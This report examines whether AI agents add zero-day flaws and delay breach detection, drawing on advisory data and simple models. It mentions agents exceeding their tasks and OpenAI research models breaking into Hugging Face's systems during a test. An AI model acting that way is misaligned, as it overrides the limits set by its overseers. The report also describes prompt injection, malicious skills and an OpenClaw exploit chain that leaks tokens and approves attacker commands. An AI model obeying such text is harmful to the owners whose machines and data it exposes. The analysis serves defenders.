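# Do AI agents increase zero-day vulnerabilities, and are the breaches they cause detected late?

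## Zero-day flaws, AI agents and breaches: the terms and the two claims

A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw that has no fix because the software's maker does not yet know about it. The name refers to the zero days the maker has had to fix it. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a command shell or another program's interface, to act over many steps with little human direction. Companies now give agents access to email, source code and payment systems, and security specialists disagree about how much danger agents add.

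Two claims recur in that argument. The first is that software built around AI agents has more unknown, exploitable flaws than conventional software. The second is that organizations take longer to notice a breach when an agent caused it. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, agent software could have many such flaws even if organizations notice the resulting breaches quickly.

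### Who makes the claims

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) contains the fullest statement of both claims. Six government security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote it jointly, and one of them, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026), announced it on 1 May. The agencies base their argument about flaws on how agents are built. An agent depends on tools, outside data and stored memory, each of which gives an attacker another way in. Its parts also act in sequence, so a compromise in one can spread to the rest. The agencies conclude that "securing agentic AI systems is more challenging than traditional digital systems".

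They use a scenario to argue that these breaches are detected late. A company lets an agent handle purchasing and gives it broad access to finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses that tool to rewrite contracts and approve payments. Because a trusted agent performs these actions under its own identity, the logs look ordinary and the company is slow to notice.

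The scenario is invented, and "harder to secure" is a broader claim than "more zero-days". Many of the purchasing company's problems come from overly broad permissions that it set itself, which no software maker can patch.

Other writers have made one claim or the other. On detection, the World Economic Forum (2025) warned that agents can be harder than people to trace and log. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026), a review of 85 papers, says that the effects of a manipulated agent may not show until it has taken many further actions. On flaws, IBM (2026) wrote that vulnerabilities are growing as quickly as companies adopt agents. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, describes the security record of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, as unlike that of any earlier open-source project.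 By September 2026, Axios had published a forecast, in *Your agents can be hacked by other agents* (2026), that attacks on agents would become the most common route into companies.

The chief marketing officer of Mimecast, a security vendor, disagrees in TechRadar's *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*. The article argues that an agent runs on an employee's access rights and carries whatever risk those rights already carried. On this view, a hijacked agent resembles a rogue employee, and a company can look for it the same way, by watching for departures from normal behavior. The article concedes that tools for stopping data theft assume a human moving files at a human pace.

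### The life of a flaw

BeyondTrust makes software that staff use to reach company computers remotely. A programmer there wrote code with a command injection flaw, which let a stranger on the network run commands on the underlying machine without logging in. The flaw was a zero-day vulnerability from the code's release until someone told BeyondTrust about it, though it did no harm as long as nobody hostile knew of it.

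An AI research agent built by Hacktron AI discovered the flaw, numbered CVE-2026-1731. Usually, a finder reports a flaw to the maker, the maker writes a fix, and a public notice follows. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), one group of attackers was exploiting this flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were within seven. They stole data and installed malicious programs. These attacks were serious, but they were not zero-day attacks. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's threat researchers gave the case as an example of an "n-day", a flaw that the maker has already patched and made public.

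The stages can also come in another order, with attackers using a flaw before a fix is available. This is called zero-day exploitation. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) describes an extortion campaign against users of Oracle's E-Business Suite, a package that companies use to run their operations. The attackers were exploiting one or two unknown flaws in it by 9 August 2025, weeks before Oracle had a patch, and the campaign became known in late September.

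People use "zero-day" so loosely that counts are hard to compare. Charrier and colleagues, who work at Google, count a flaw as a zero-day only if someone used it in an attack before a public patch, and they found 90 in 2025. Palo Alto Networks, as Network World's *Palo Alto Networks at Black Hat* reports, applied the word to 99.4% of the 14,090 flaws that its AI system found in open-source software in two months, because no public database listed them. In Business Standard's *Security will become a prerequisite for scaling AI*, the head of Indusface, another security company, cites 3,227 zero-days in half a year. Most of the difference between these figures may come from the definition, so they don't show that zero-days have multiplied.

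### Four rates under one name

"The rate of zero-days" can mean the rate at which programmers introduce flaws, the rate at which anyone discovers them, the rate at which makers disclose them, or the rate at which attackers exploit them before a fix. A simple account ties these together. The stock of zero-day vulnerabilities in the world at the end of a month is

stock at the start + flaws introduced − flaws the makers learn of − flaws that disappear with retired code.

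When an attacker privately discovers a flaw, the stock of flaws doesn't change, but that flaw becomes dangerous. When a researcher discovers and reports a flaw, it is removed from the stock, so more discovery can mean less exploitation. For example, Google's agent Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that attackers already knew about but had not yet developed into a working attack. IBM's *The front of the cyber kill chain just moved* reports that the developers patched it before any campaign began. This added one flaw to the counts of discovery and disclosure, and probably prevented one from being added to the count of exploitation.

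A flaw can be discovered decades after it was introduced. In early 2026 the security company AISLE found twelve previously unknown flaws in OpenSSL, the library that encrypts much internet traffic. Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing, and your patch cycle wasn't built for this* (2026) dates one of them to 1998. Its discovery raised the figures for 2026 but doesn't show how carefully people wrote code that year. Discovered flaws also aren't always disclosed. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) notes that large cloud providers often repair flaws in their own running systems without announcing them.

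Disclosed vulnerabilities have increased faster than exploited zero-days. Submissions to the US National Vulnerability Database rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to the official figure that Greig cites, but Google counted fewer exploited zero-days in 2025 than the 100 it counted in 2023. Monthly disclosures then doubled during 2026, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, while exploited zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026. The gap is widest for AI software. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 flaws were disclosed in AI-related products in 2026, over half of them in frameworks for running agents. It also reports that Google had seen no zero-day exploitation of AI infrastructure by the end of September.

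The claim about agent software concerns the rate at which it introduces flaws, which is the one rate nobody can observe as it happens. Every count in circulation measures discovery, disclosure or attack, so using one to judge the quality of agent software requires further evidence.

### What an agent is, and how it could change the rates

A chatbot returns text to a person, who decides what to do with it. Hossain and colleagues say an agent built on a language model must do four things: take in information from its surroundings, plan and carry out several steps, call outside tools, and update its memory based on the results. The model can do little of this alone. It relies on agent software, an ordinary program that supplies the tools, memory, permissions and connections to other services.

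That program can have flaws like any other. LiteLLM, which companies use to route requests to language models, had a command injection flaw of the same general type as BeyondTrust's. Agent software is also vulnerable to prompt injection, a weakness that conventional programs mostly lack. Someone places text in an email, web page or document so that the agent reading it follows the text as an instruction. The term "zero-day" doesn't fit prompt injection well, because makers already know of the general danger, though they have no general fix. But a particular path from a hostile email to a dangerous tool can be both unknown to the maker and fixable, which makes it a zero-day vulnerability.

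Agents may also add flaws to software that contains no AI when they write its code. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, published on Schneier on Security in April 2026, the security technologist Bruce Schneier argued that programs AI writes on demand are generally full of vulnerabilities, because the models write insecure code and the people prompting them do not understand security. He added that outsiders can rarely get hold of a program made for one user, so attackers are less likely to reach its flaws. An increase in flaws therefore need not increase the number that are exploited.

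Agents can also find flaws that other people made. This adds no new flaws, but it speeds up discovery, and the consequence depends on who runs the agent. NYU Tandon's *AI agents are getting better at writing code* describes a 2025 test by Berkeley researchers in which AI systems searched 188 open-source codebases and found 15 zero-day vulnerabilities. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of NYU expected more zero-day attacks to follow. He reasoned that they had been rare only because few people had the skill to find and exploit flaws. Palo Alto's figure of 14,090 gives an idea of how far the searching has come since. If those attacks arrive, they will be a consequence of AI agents, but they will not show that agent software is worse than other software.

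### Three kinds of breach

An agent-caused breach is unauthorized access or disclosure that results from an agent's own actions, because someone misled it, its owner misconfigured it, or it went beyond its task. In the best-known example, from July 2026, two OpenAI research models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a security test.

Attackers can use a flaw in agent software to cause a breach without any model making a mistake. They have exploited the LiteLLM flaw, which gives them control of the host machine and the access keys stored on it, much as they would exploit a flaw in a mail server.

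Attackers can also use an agent as a tool. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 targets. The agent did what its operator wanted, and the victims did not need to have any AI of their own.

A single breach can fit more than one category. TechRadar's *Navigating the 'new normal'* reports that an operator known as JadePuffer used an agent to break into a server running Langflow, a framework for building agents, and encrypt 1,300 database records for ransom. The attack used an agent and entered through agent software, but the victim's own agents did not cause it. The claim about late detection concerns only breaches caused by an organization's own agents, and most news reports of "AI attacks" describe other kinds of incidents.

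### Records, clocks and a fair comparison

Makers announce flaws in security advisories, public notices that describe the flaw, its severity and usually its fix. Many flaws also receive a CVE number, an identifier in the public register of known vulnerabilities. The number of advisories and the number of CVEs can differ widely. *ASTELD* reports more than 100 advisories but just over ten CVEs for OpenClaw's first months of fame. A CVE record has no standard field to show that an AI found the flaw. A separate list, CWE, numbers the types of weakness, such as command injection and improper access control. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) uses CWE to sort reported weaknesses in OpenClaw and places 184 of 521 under failures of access control, a category that long predates agents.

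The usual measure of how late a breach is detected is dwell time, which is how long an intruder is present before anyone detects the intrusion. Firms that investigate breaches calculate it from their own cases. It suits agents poorly because an agent can leak records during its normal work with no intruder involved. Detection lag is a more general measure of the time from the start of a breach until a responsible organization recognizes it as a breach.

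IBTimes UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'* retells an example that David Kennedy, a former NSA hacker, gave on CNN. He said attackers using more than 30 types of agent stole a client's data and encrypted its files in 14 minutes, and the company noticed about four and a half hours later. Kennedy is the only source for this account, and the client is unnamed.

Attribution means establishing who or what carried out the actions, and it comes after detection. The World Economic Forum's warning about tracing agents is mostly about attribution, because it concerns audits after a breach, which begin once someone has noticed it.

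A fair test of the claim about flaws would compare agent software with conventional software of the same exposure, age and scrutiny. Exposure covers how many copies are running, how many of them strangers can reach over the internet, and what each copy can access. *ASTELD* cites reports of roughly 500,000 OpenClaw installations open to the internet, so a program with a few hundred users would not be a fair comparison. Age matters because researchers have had years to remove the easy flaws from old programs, so an agent product in its first year should be compared with a conventional product in its first year.

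Scrutiny is the hardest factor to equalize when comparing agents with ordinary software. Palo Alto found 14,090 flaws in 3,915 open-source projects after two months of searching, an average of between three and four per project. Ordinary software yields many unknown flaws once someone looks, and people have been looking hard at agents. A proper test would search both kinds of program with the same tools and effort, and report the flaws found for a given amount of code.

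Testing whether breaches caused by agents are detected late requires comparing them with other breaches of similar kinds, in organizations that keep similar logs. Even then, the known cases lean toward breaches that people noticed quickly, because a breach enters the statistics only when someone finds it and companies have not been running agents for long. If an agent began leaking data in the summer of 2026 and nobody has caught it, that breach is missing from the average detection time.

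## Reasons to expect more or fewer unknown flaws

People who expect AI agents to bring more zero-day vulnerabilities point to how agent software is built and how much code agents write. Skeptics answer that most of this applies to any new software, and that agents also find and remove flaws. Both could be partly right, since agents could increase both the rate at which flaws enter software and the rate at which they are removed.

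### Young code with many connections

Agent software is new, and some of it became popular before its makers had a routine for handling security reports. OpenClaw first appeared in November 2025 under another name. Within weeks of its relaunch in January 2026, more than 200,000 users had starred it on the code-hosting site GitHub. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) reports that OpenClaw had no mature process for disclosing flaws at that point.

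Agents aren't the only young software, though, and youth matters less than one might expect. *Milk or Wine*, by Ozment and Schechter, followed the operating system OpenBSD for seven and a half years. At the end, 61% of the lines of code dated from before the study, as did 62% of the reported flaws. Old code had about as many reported flaws per line as new code. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the study to 22 years and found that OpenBSD did become more secure, but that its developers were not necessarily writing safer code than before.

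Attackers also need time to learn a new program. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) examined 700 releases of 38 popular programs. In 62% of them, the wait for the first exploitable flaw was longer than the wait between the first and the second. The paper called this early period a honeymoon and found it was shorter when a release reused old code. A young program can therefore have many zero-day vulnerabilities but few attacks. OpenClaw had almost no honeymoon, because a coordinated audit produced 73 advisories within three weeks of the relaunch.

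The connections between services are a better reason to expect more flaws, because they remain as the code ages. OpenClaw links a model to more than fifteen outside services and systems, and separate parts of the program each run their own trust checks. Fifteen services form 105 possible pairs, and a developer can check every service but still miss what happens when a message from one triggers an action in another. Hossain and colleagues attribute agents' insecurity to this kind of coupling. But browsers and company login systems also connect many services, so the problem isn't unique to agents.

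### Text that becomes commands

A conventional program's code determines what it does, so an attacker who can't change the code has to find a mistake in how it handles input. An agent's behavior also depends on the model's output. When the model produces a tool call, the program around it carries out the call, for example by running a shell command or sending a message. Anyone who can add text to the model's input can try to influence those actions.

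In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why prompt injection is hard to fix. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into something like a web form, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which separate commands from the user's text so that the database never runs that text. A language model has no such separation because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed. If so, makers can keep closing individual attack paths and others will remain.

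However, most of the flaws people find in agent software are of familiar types. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) makes this point from IBM's tests of two commercial agent products. Suwansathit and colleagues classify only 11 of 470 OpenClaw advisories as flaws in the text the model reads. That count may understate prompt injection, because makers have less reason to issue an advisory for a weakness they can't patch. A flaw of a familiar type is still a zero-day vulnerability until the maker learns of it. Familiarity mainly makes flaws easier to prevent and search for. Even so, the IBM team found that commercial agents had weaknesses similar to those of open-source agents, despite stricter review.

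Broad permissions mostly increase the damage a flaw can do. According to David C, the worst a prompt injection can do is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Permissions can also add to the number of flaws, since a bug that is harmless in a program with no access to anything valuable becomes a vulnerability in one that can read a company's mail. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion, that a model reading a stranger's text should have only the stranger's privileges. Under this rule, an agent that sorts mail from the public would have no access to payments. The rule would also restrict agents from acting on incoming mail, which is one of the things people want them for.

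### More code than people can review

Agents also write a great deal of ordinary software. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), GitHub counted more than 17 million pull requests a month from agents in June 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague traditionally reads before it is added.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment written by a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers covered 84% of pull requests by the end.

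The company's measures of quality did not get worse. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But this is weak evidence about zero-days, because developers reverse a change when something visibly breaks, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for years without breaking anything.

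People didn't review everything before agents arrived, either. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of the agent-written pull requests in its sample. But in projects with pull requests from both agents and people, its counts imply that a human took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' requests and 31% of the people's. The reviews did differ in kind, as about a quarter of the human comments on agents' requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix something.

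*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) likewise found that, at least in popular projects, agents' pull requests contained "security smells", patterns in code that can indicate a weakness, no more often than people's did. The total number of flaws could still rise, because a company that merges three times as many changes, with the same share of them flawed, adds three times as many flaws.

### Agents that search for flaws

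Thomas Ptacek, who found and exploited flaws professionally for 15 years, expects agents to cause a flood of vulnerabilities, mainly by discovering old ones. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, Ptacek describes how Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic ran a short script that went through a project file by file, each time asking Claude Opus 4.6 to find an exploitable flaw. Carlini then gave each report back to the model to verify. Anthropic's team found 500 confirmed, serious flaws with the model, and Ptacek puts the success rate of Carlini's process at almost 100%.

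Like Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, Ptacek thinks a shortage of experts has limited attacks, and he adds that it protected unglamorous targets most. The best attackers studied browsers and phones, which were worth the effort, and left routers, printers and hospital equipment alone. Agents reduce the expert time each target takes, so attackers can search everything, including devices that someone must update in person.

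### A simple model

The effects of adding flaws and finding them faster can be combined in a small model. Suppose *a* new flaws enter the world's software each year. Defenders find any given unknown flaw at rate *d* a year and fix it at once. Attackers find it at rate *x* and use it, which gives it away. If the stock of unknown flaws is *S*, it changes each year by

*a* − (*d* + *x*)*S*.

The stock is steady when this is zero, so *S* = *a*/(*d* + *x*). Attackers then exploit *xS* = *ax*/(*d* + *x*) zero-days a year. All the numbers in the table are invented, and each later case starts from the stock of 200 in the first row.

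| Case | *a* | *d* | *x* | Stock in the long run | Exploited per year at first | Exploited per year in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Twice as many new flaws | 200 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 400 | 20 | 40 |
| Faster searching | 100 | 4 | 0.5 | 22 | 100 | 11 |
| Both changes | 200 | 4 | 0.5 | 44 | 100 | 22 |

Doubling the inflow eventually doubles exploitation, but slowly. It takes about 17 months to get halfway, from 20 a year to 30.

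Faster searching, by contrast, raises exploitation first and lowers it later. Attackers begin with a stock of 200 old flaws and search it five times as fast, so exploitation jumps from 20 flaws a year to 100. Defenders search ten times as fast and remove most of the stock, which brings exploitation back to 20 a year after about six months and eventually to about 11. Because of the early burst, the total number of exploited flaws takes a little over two years to fall below what it would have been without the change. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy paper named after an Anthropic model, anticipates a similar "discovery boom" as models uncover flaws that have built up over years.

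With both changes together, exploitation ends at 22 a year, close to where it began. The long-run answer depends on the inflow and on how much faster defenders are than attackers. If everything speeds up equally, attackers exploit more flaws. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) uses a single AI factor to scale the rates at which flaws arrive, are exploited and are patched. Doubling all three rates in the example above leaves the stock at 200 but raises exploitation to 40 a year. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (2026) cites earlier work that similarly found that equal use of AI by attackers and defenders can raise the rate of breaches.

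### Slow fixes and endless flaws

The model's most generous assumption is that defenders fix a flaw as soon as they find it. If fixes instead took three months on average, and attackers kept finding flaws at the same rate in the meantime, attackers would exploit 22 unfixed flaws a year at the original search rates and 21 at the faster rates. Almost all of the long-run benefit of faster searching would disappear. If fixes took a year, faster searching would raise the number of exploited flaws from 27 to 41 a year. Makers would know about many more flaws, but attackers could still find and use them until they were fixed.

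Fixes are also likely to slow down as reports pile up. In the faster case, defenders would find about 245 flaws in the first year, up from 80 a year. A team able to fix 150 a year would end that year with about 95 still unfixed. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models this limit and adds that overloaded staff get worse at choosing what to fix first, so dangerous flaws wait behind minor ones. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats finding and patching as separate bottlenecks and concludes that defenders must improve both to stay ahead of attackers who use AI.

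Customers then have to install the fix. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) estimated that after 100 days only about half of all machines had patches for half of all vulnerabilities. Attacks in that period aren't zero-day attacks, but they do the same damage. If AI tools wrote both patches and exploits instantly, 30% more systems would be exposed on day 100 than without the tools, according to CSET's summary of the paper.

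The model also assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, so a determined search can find nearly all of them. Lohn and Jackson doubted this for some kinds of search. Fuzzing, which feeds a program varied inputs until it crashes, finds fewer and fewer flaws and soon stops finding new ones. People working separately slow down much less, and there is no way to calculate when they will stop finding flaws. Lohn and Jackson concluded that a tool that is only faster helps defenders, while a more creative one might do more harm than good. Agents that read code and reason about it seem more like the people than the fuzzer, so the burst of exploitation could last longer than the model suggests.

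Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* took this doubt further in the early 2000s. It could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a program at a constant rate for years, as if the supply were endless. If so, attackers would be unlikely to rediscover any particular flaw, and publishing it would mostly help them. OpenBSD's improvement over 22 years is evidence against a constant rate, at least for a carefully maintained program.

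### Instant software

In an essay on his blog, Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier considers a future of "instant software", which AI writes when people need it and which they delete afterwards. Besides the difficulty of getting a copy to study, he gives two reasons why attackers may gain little from flaws in such programs. Deleting a program also removes its flaws. And when every organization runs different code, an attacker who does the work of finding a flaw can't use it against thousands of victims.

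In the model, the number of flaws attackers exploit depends heavily on how soon users delete programs. Suppose AI adds 1,000 flaws a year to private programs that nobody checks, and attackers find each flaw at the original rate of 0.1 a year. If users delete programs after a week on average, the stock is about 19 flaws and attackers exploit 2 a year. If they keep programs for five years on average, the stock is over 3,300 and attackers exploit 333 a year. Schneier accepts that many of these programs will stay on networks for a long time, and that some will end up in shared libraries where attackers can download them. His argument therefore depends on how soon users delete these programs, which nobody has measured yet.

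Schneier expects defenders to have the advantage in new software if AI gets good at writing secure code and fixing flaws. He is less sure about old software, especially in internet-connected devices, which often have no security team and sometimes can't accept patches. He also expects the remaining flaws to be subtle and valuable. Attackers would use them either sparingly, to avoid detection, or quickly and widely, to profit before a patch. The essay is deliberately optimistic. Six months earlier, Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) warned in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that agents could tip the balance completely toward attackers unless new AI defenses appeared.

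Louis Nyffenegger (2026), founder of the security training company PentesterLab, thinks defenders already benefit most from AI, including in long-lived software. Teams that sell exploits work in secrecy and can't send their targets' code to an outside AI company, so they use weaker models on their own machines, while defenders can run the best models on their own code. Modern attacks often need several flaws in a row, for example one to enter a browser and another to escape its protective sandbox, so a defender can stop the attack by fixing any one of them. Defenders can also rewrite fragile code without first proving that it is exploitable.

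The secrecy argument is weaker than it seems, because the Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught in 2025 used Anthropic's own hosted coding agent, and Ptacek expected freely downloadable models to catch up within nine months. Ptacek also expects agents to get through layered defenses by treating each layer as another instance of the same problem, though a colleague at a large vendor disagreed. Nyffenegger's argument applies best to a company that owns its code, searches it regularly for flaws and can update its customers quickly, and hardly applies to a hospital with a ten-year-old scanner.

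### What the arguments predict

Both sides expect people to discover more flaws, so a rising count doesn't favor either. The age of the flawed code is better evidence. If agents are adding many flaws, a growing share of those discovered should be in code written since 2025. If Ptacek is right, most should be in code older than the agents.

If agent software has flaws because it is new, an agent product should have about as many as other products of the same age and size that people have searched equally hard, and the difference from older software should shrink with time. If the cause is the connections or the shared channel for instructions and data, the difference should persist, and text that the model reads should trigger more of the flaws. If the cause is too little review, flaws per thousand changes should rise most in projects where human review fell most.

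If AI speeds up the search for flaws, the number of exploited zero-days should jump and then fall. The fall should come first in products that update themselves, such as browsers, and late or never in routers and industrial equipment. If Nyffenegger is right, there should be little or no jump in software whose makers constantly search it for flaws. An increase caused only by new flaws would build up over years, so a flat count in 2026 wouldn't rule it out. If Schneier is right, attackers will concentrate on widely shared code and rarely break in through programs written for a single user, unless people have kept those programs running for years.

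## Published security advisories for agent software

A large set of security advisories shows which flaws in a program went unnoticed until someone looked closely. It can also help test two explanations for why agents might be insecure. Many advisories should involve text that the model reads if the main cause is that the model receives instructions and data in a single stream. If the number of connections matters most, the flaws should cluster where the parts of a program meet.

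### OpenClaw's 470 advisories

Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University studied 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. The advisories arrived in three waves. The coordinated audit produced 73 by 16 February. Another 150 followed in the last twelve days of February, while developers were still merging fixes for the first group. The remaining 247 came over the next six and a half weeks, as more researchers joined and the project got better at handling reports. The pace rose from about 4 a day to more than 12, then fell to about 5. The code can't have become three times worse and recovered that quickly, so most of the change in pace must come from how hard people were searching and how fast the project published.

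OpenClaw runs on its owner's computer and receives instructions through chat apps. It has a separate adapter for each of 15 messaging platforms, such as Telegram and Slack, which checks whether the sender is on a list of allowed people. The message then goes to the gateway, which authenticates connections and routes traffic between the other parts. The agent runtime sends the message to a language model, along with the earlier conversation and any "skills", which are instruction files that users can download from a public registry. If the model outputs a command to run on the owner's machine, the gateway passes it to a local process with broad privileges, which checks it against a list of approved commands before running it. Some commands run inside a container, an isolated environment meant to limit the damage they can do.

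| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 121 | 25.7% |
| Message channels | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy (the check against approved commands) | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch (passing the model's requests to tools) | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plug-ins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| Model context (the text the model reads) | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other parts | 6 | 1.3% |

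The gateway and the message channels account for just over half of the advisories. The gateway has the most serious ones, with 7 rated critical and 47 high. This distribution fits the explanation based on connections better than the one based on the model's single stream of text.

However, some attacks on the model never lead to an advisory. In one case, an attacker published a skill that supposedly fetched stock prices. Its instructions required the user to first install another program, which was malware, and an agent that loaded the skill would pass these instructions on to the user. *What OpenClaw reveals about agentic AI security risks* (Ristig and Hill, 2026) describes a campaign that uploaded more than 1,100 malicious skills to the same registry. An attack like this works even if OpenClaw's code does exactly what its developers intended, so it may not appear in a count of coding flaws.

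The distribution also changed as the collection grew. In February, when it held 190 advisories, the command policy had the largest share, at 24%. By April its count had risen from 46 to 77, but its share had fallen to 16% because the counts for the gateway and the channels had more than tripled. Judged by share of advisories, OpenClaw's weakest part was therefore different in February and April.

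### How moderate flaws combine

Each part of OpenClaw did its own trust checks, so different developers could repeat the same mistake. Many messaging platforms give each user a permanent ID and a name the user can change. Several adapters accepted either one when checking whether a sender was allowed. If an owner had allowed "alice", a stranger on Nextcloud Talk could change their display name to "alice" and give the agent orders.

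Thirteen advisories describe this mistake, in the adapters for Telegram, Discord, Google Chat and other platforms. The developers had written a test to confirm that Telegram usernames worked for this purpose, and the fix changed the test to confirm that they did not. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared identity check would have prevented all thirteen.

Scattered checks also let an attacker combine flaws. In the study's main example, the attack had three steps:

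1. A tool let the model choose the address of the gateway it would connect to. An attacker who could influence the model could supply their own address, and the agent would send its access token there while connecting.
2. With that token, the attacker could connect to the real gateway as an authorized operator.
3. The gateway let operators change the list of approved commands remotely. The attacker could approve a command of their own, which the local process would then run.

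The flaws behind these steps were rated moderate or high, but together they gave an attacker control of the owner's machine. The tool relied on callers to supply a safe address, and the gateway let anyone allowed to run commands also change the rules for those commands. No check covered the whole sequence. A company that ranks flaws one at a time could therefore put off fixing a moderate flaw that completes a serious attack. However, fixing any one of these flaws breaks this particular chain.

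Later flaws can form new chains if the design stays the same. The command policy had a similar problem, because it checked how a command was spelled while the shell interpreted the command by its own rules. Researchers found three unrelated ways to get a forbidden command past the filter, and the developers patched each one separately within three days. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend that the filter work out what the shell will do with a command, since a longer list of forbidden spellings would leave the same gap.

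Conventional programs also have scattered checks and filters that attackers can fool. An agent makes the first step of an attack easier, because an attacker who can't connect to the program may still be able to send it text.

### Advisories across AI packages

OpenClaw could be unusual, since it became popular so quickly. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) studied a broader group of 295 advisories that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026. They found these advisories by searching for words such as "llm", "openai", "langchain" and "mcp". The advisories affected 133 software packages, which the team classified by reading their documentation. Language models were central to 84 of the packages, and another 16 were general tools that people often use with language models, such as databases. The remaining 33, a quarter of the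 packages, had little or nothing to do with language models, but they accounted for only 35 of the advisories.

The team found no new type of code-level weakness. Code injection was the most common, with 24 cases, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization, with 22 each. In unsafe deserialization, a program loads stored data in a way that lets the data run code. All three types long predate language models.

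This result is weaker than it sounds, because advisories classify flaws using CWE, a list developed mostly for conventional programs, so a new kind of weakness might get an old label. For example, an advisory for spacy-llm, a package that connects language models to text-processing software, labels the flaw as code injection. The label is correct but doesn't show that the attack goes through a prompt template.

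To capture this missing information, the team took a random sample of 100 advisories from the relevant packages. Two researchers independently labelled each one using a list of ten risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a software security foundation, and could give an advisory more than one label. Supply chain risks, which come from the outside models, tools and libraries used to build a product, appeared in 44 advisories. Excessive agency, where a model has more freedom or permissions than is safe, appeared in 20, and prompt injection in 18. Ten of the 18 prompt injection cases also involved excessive agency. In a typical case, hostile text changed what the model asked a tool to do, and the tool ran the result as a command.

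The two studies counted differently, so the 18% for prompt injection can't be compared directly with the 2.3% of OpenClaw advisories that concern the model's context. The OpenClaw study assigned each advisory to one part of the program, so an attack that began with hostile text and then bypassed the command policy could be counted only under the command policy. The 2.3% therefore probably understates how often hostile text is involved.

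The 44% for supply chain risks is harder to interpret because most of these packages are components that other developers build on, so almost any flaw in them is a supply chain risk for someone. The same would be true of many ordinary packages, but the team did not label those for comparison.

About a fifth of the 295 advisories had no fix when the team collected them. These flaws were no longer zero-day vulnerabilities, but users were just as exposed to them, and attackers could read the published descriptions.

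### Flaws inherited from ordinary components

Agent software also includes ordinary open-source libraries for tasks such as fetching web pages or converting documents. A flaw in a library gets its own CVE number and usually isn't counted as a flaw in the agent. *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems* (Ji, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when an agent uses a component with a known flaw.

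They began with 52 such flaws. For each one, they built a task and an input that met the conditions for triggering it, then recorded what happened as an agent carried out the task. In 51 cases, the flaw had a real effect on security. In 32 of these, the effect reached the model's input, for example when a tool returned the contents of a file it should not have been able to open. In 15, the effect appeared in the tool's output, but the software around the model removed or lost it before it reached the model. In the other 4, the effect never appeared in the tool's output.

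The team then built OSCAR, which runs the same task with the flawed and fixed versions of a component and checks whether the differences match what the patch was meant to change. They applied it to five agent programs, including the coding agents Goose and OpenCode. A scanner linked the programs' components to 303 CVEs. The team found only 25 cases in which normal use of an agent could reach the flawed code, and OSCAR detected a real effect in nine of them. Those nine cases involved five CVEs, because several agents used the same components.

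One case involved Requests, a popular Python library for communicating with websites. The team asked OpenCode to summarize a support incident using an outdated version of the library. Requests sent a stored login credential to the wrong server, and the credential then appeared in the text that OpenCode sent to the model. This did not happen with the fixed version. A conventional program using the old version could also leak the credential to the wrong server, but the agent also passed it to a model, which may run on another company's computers.

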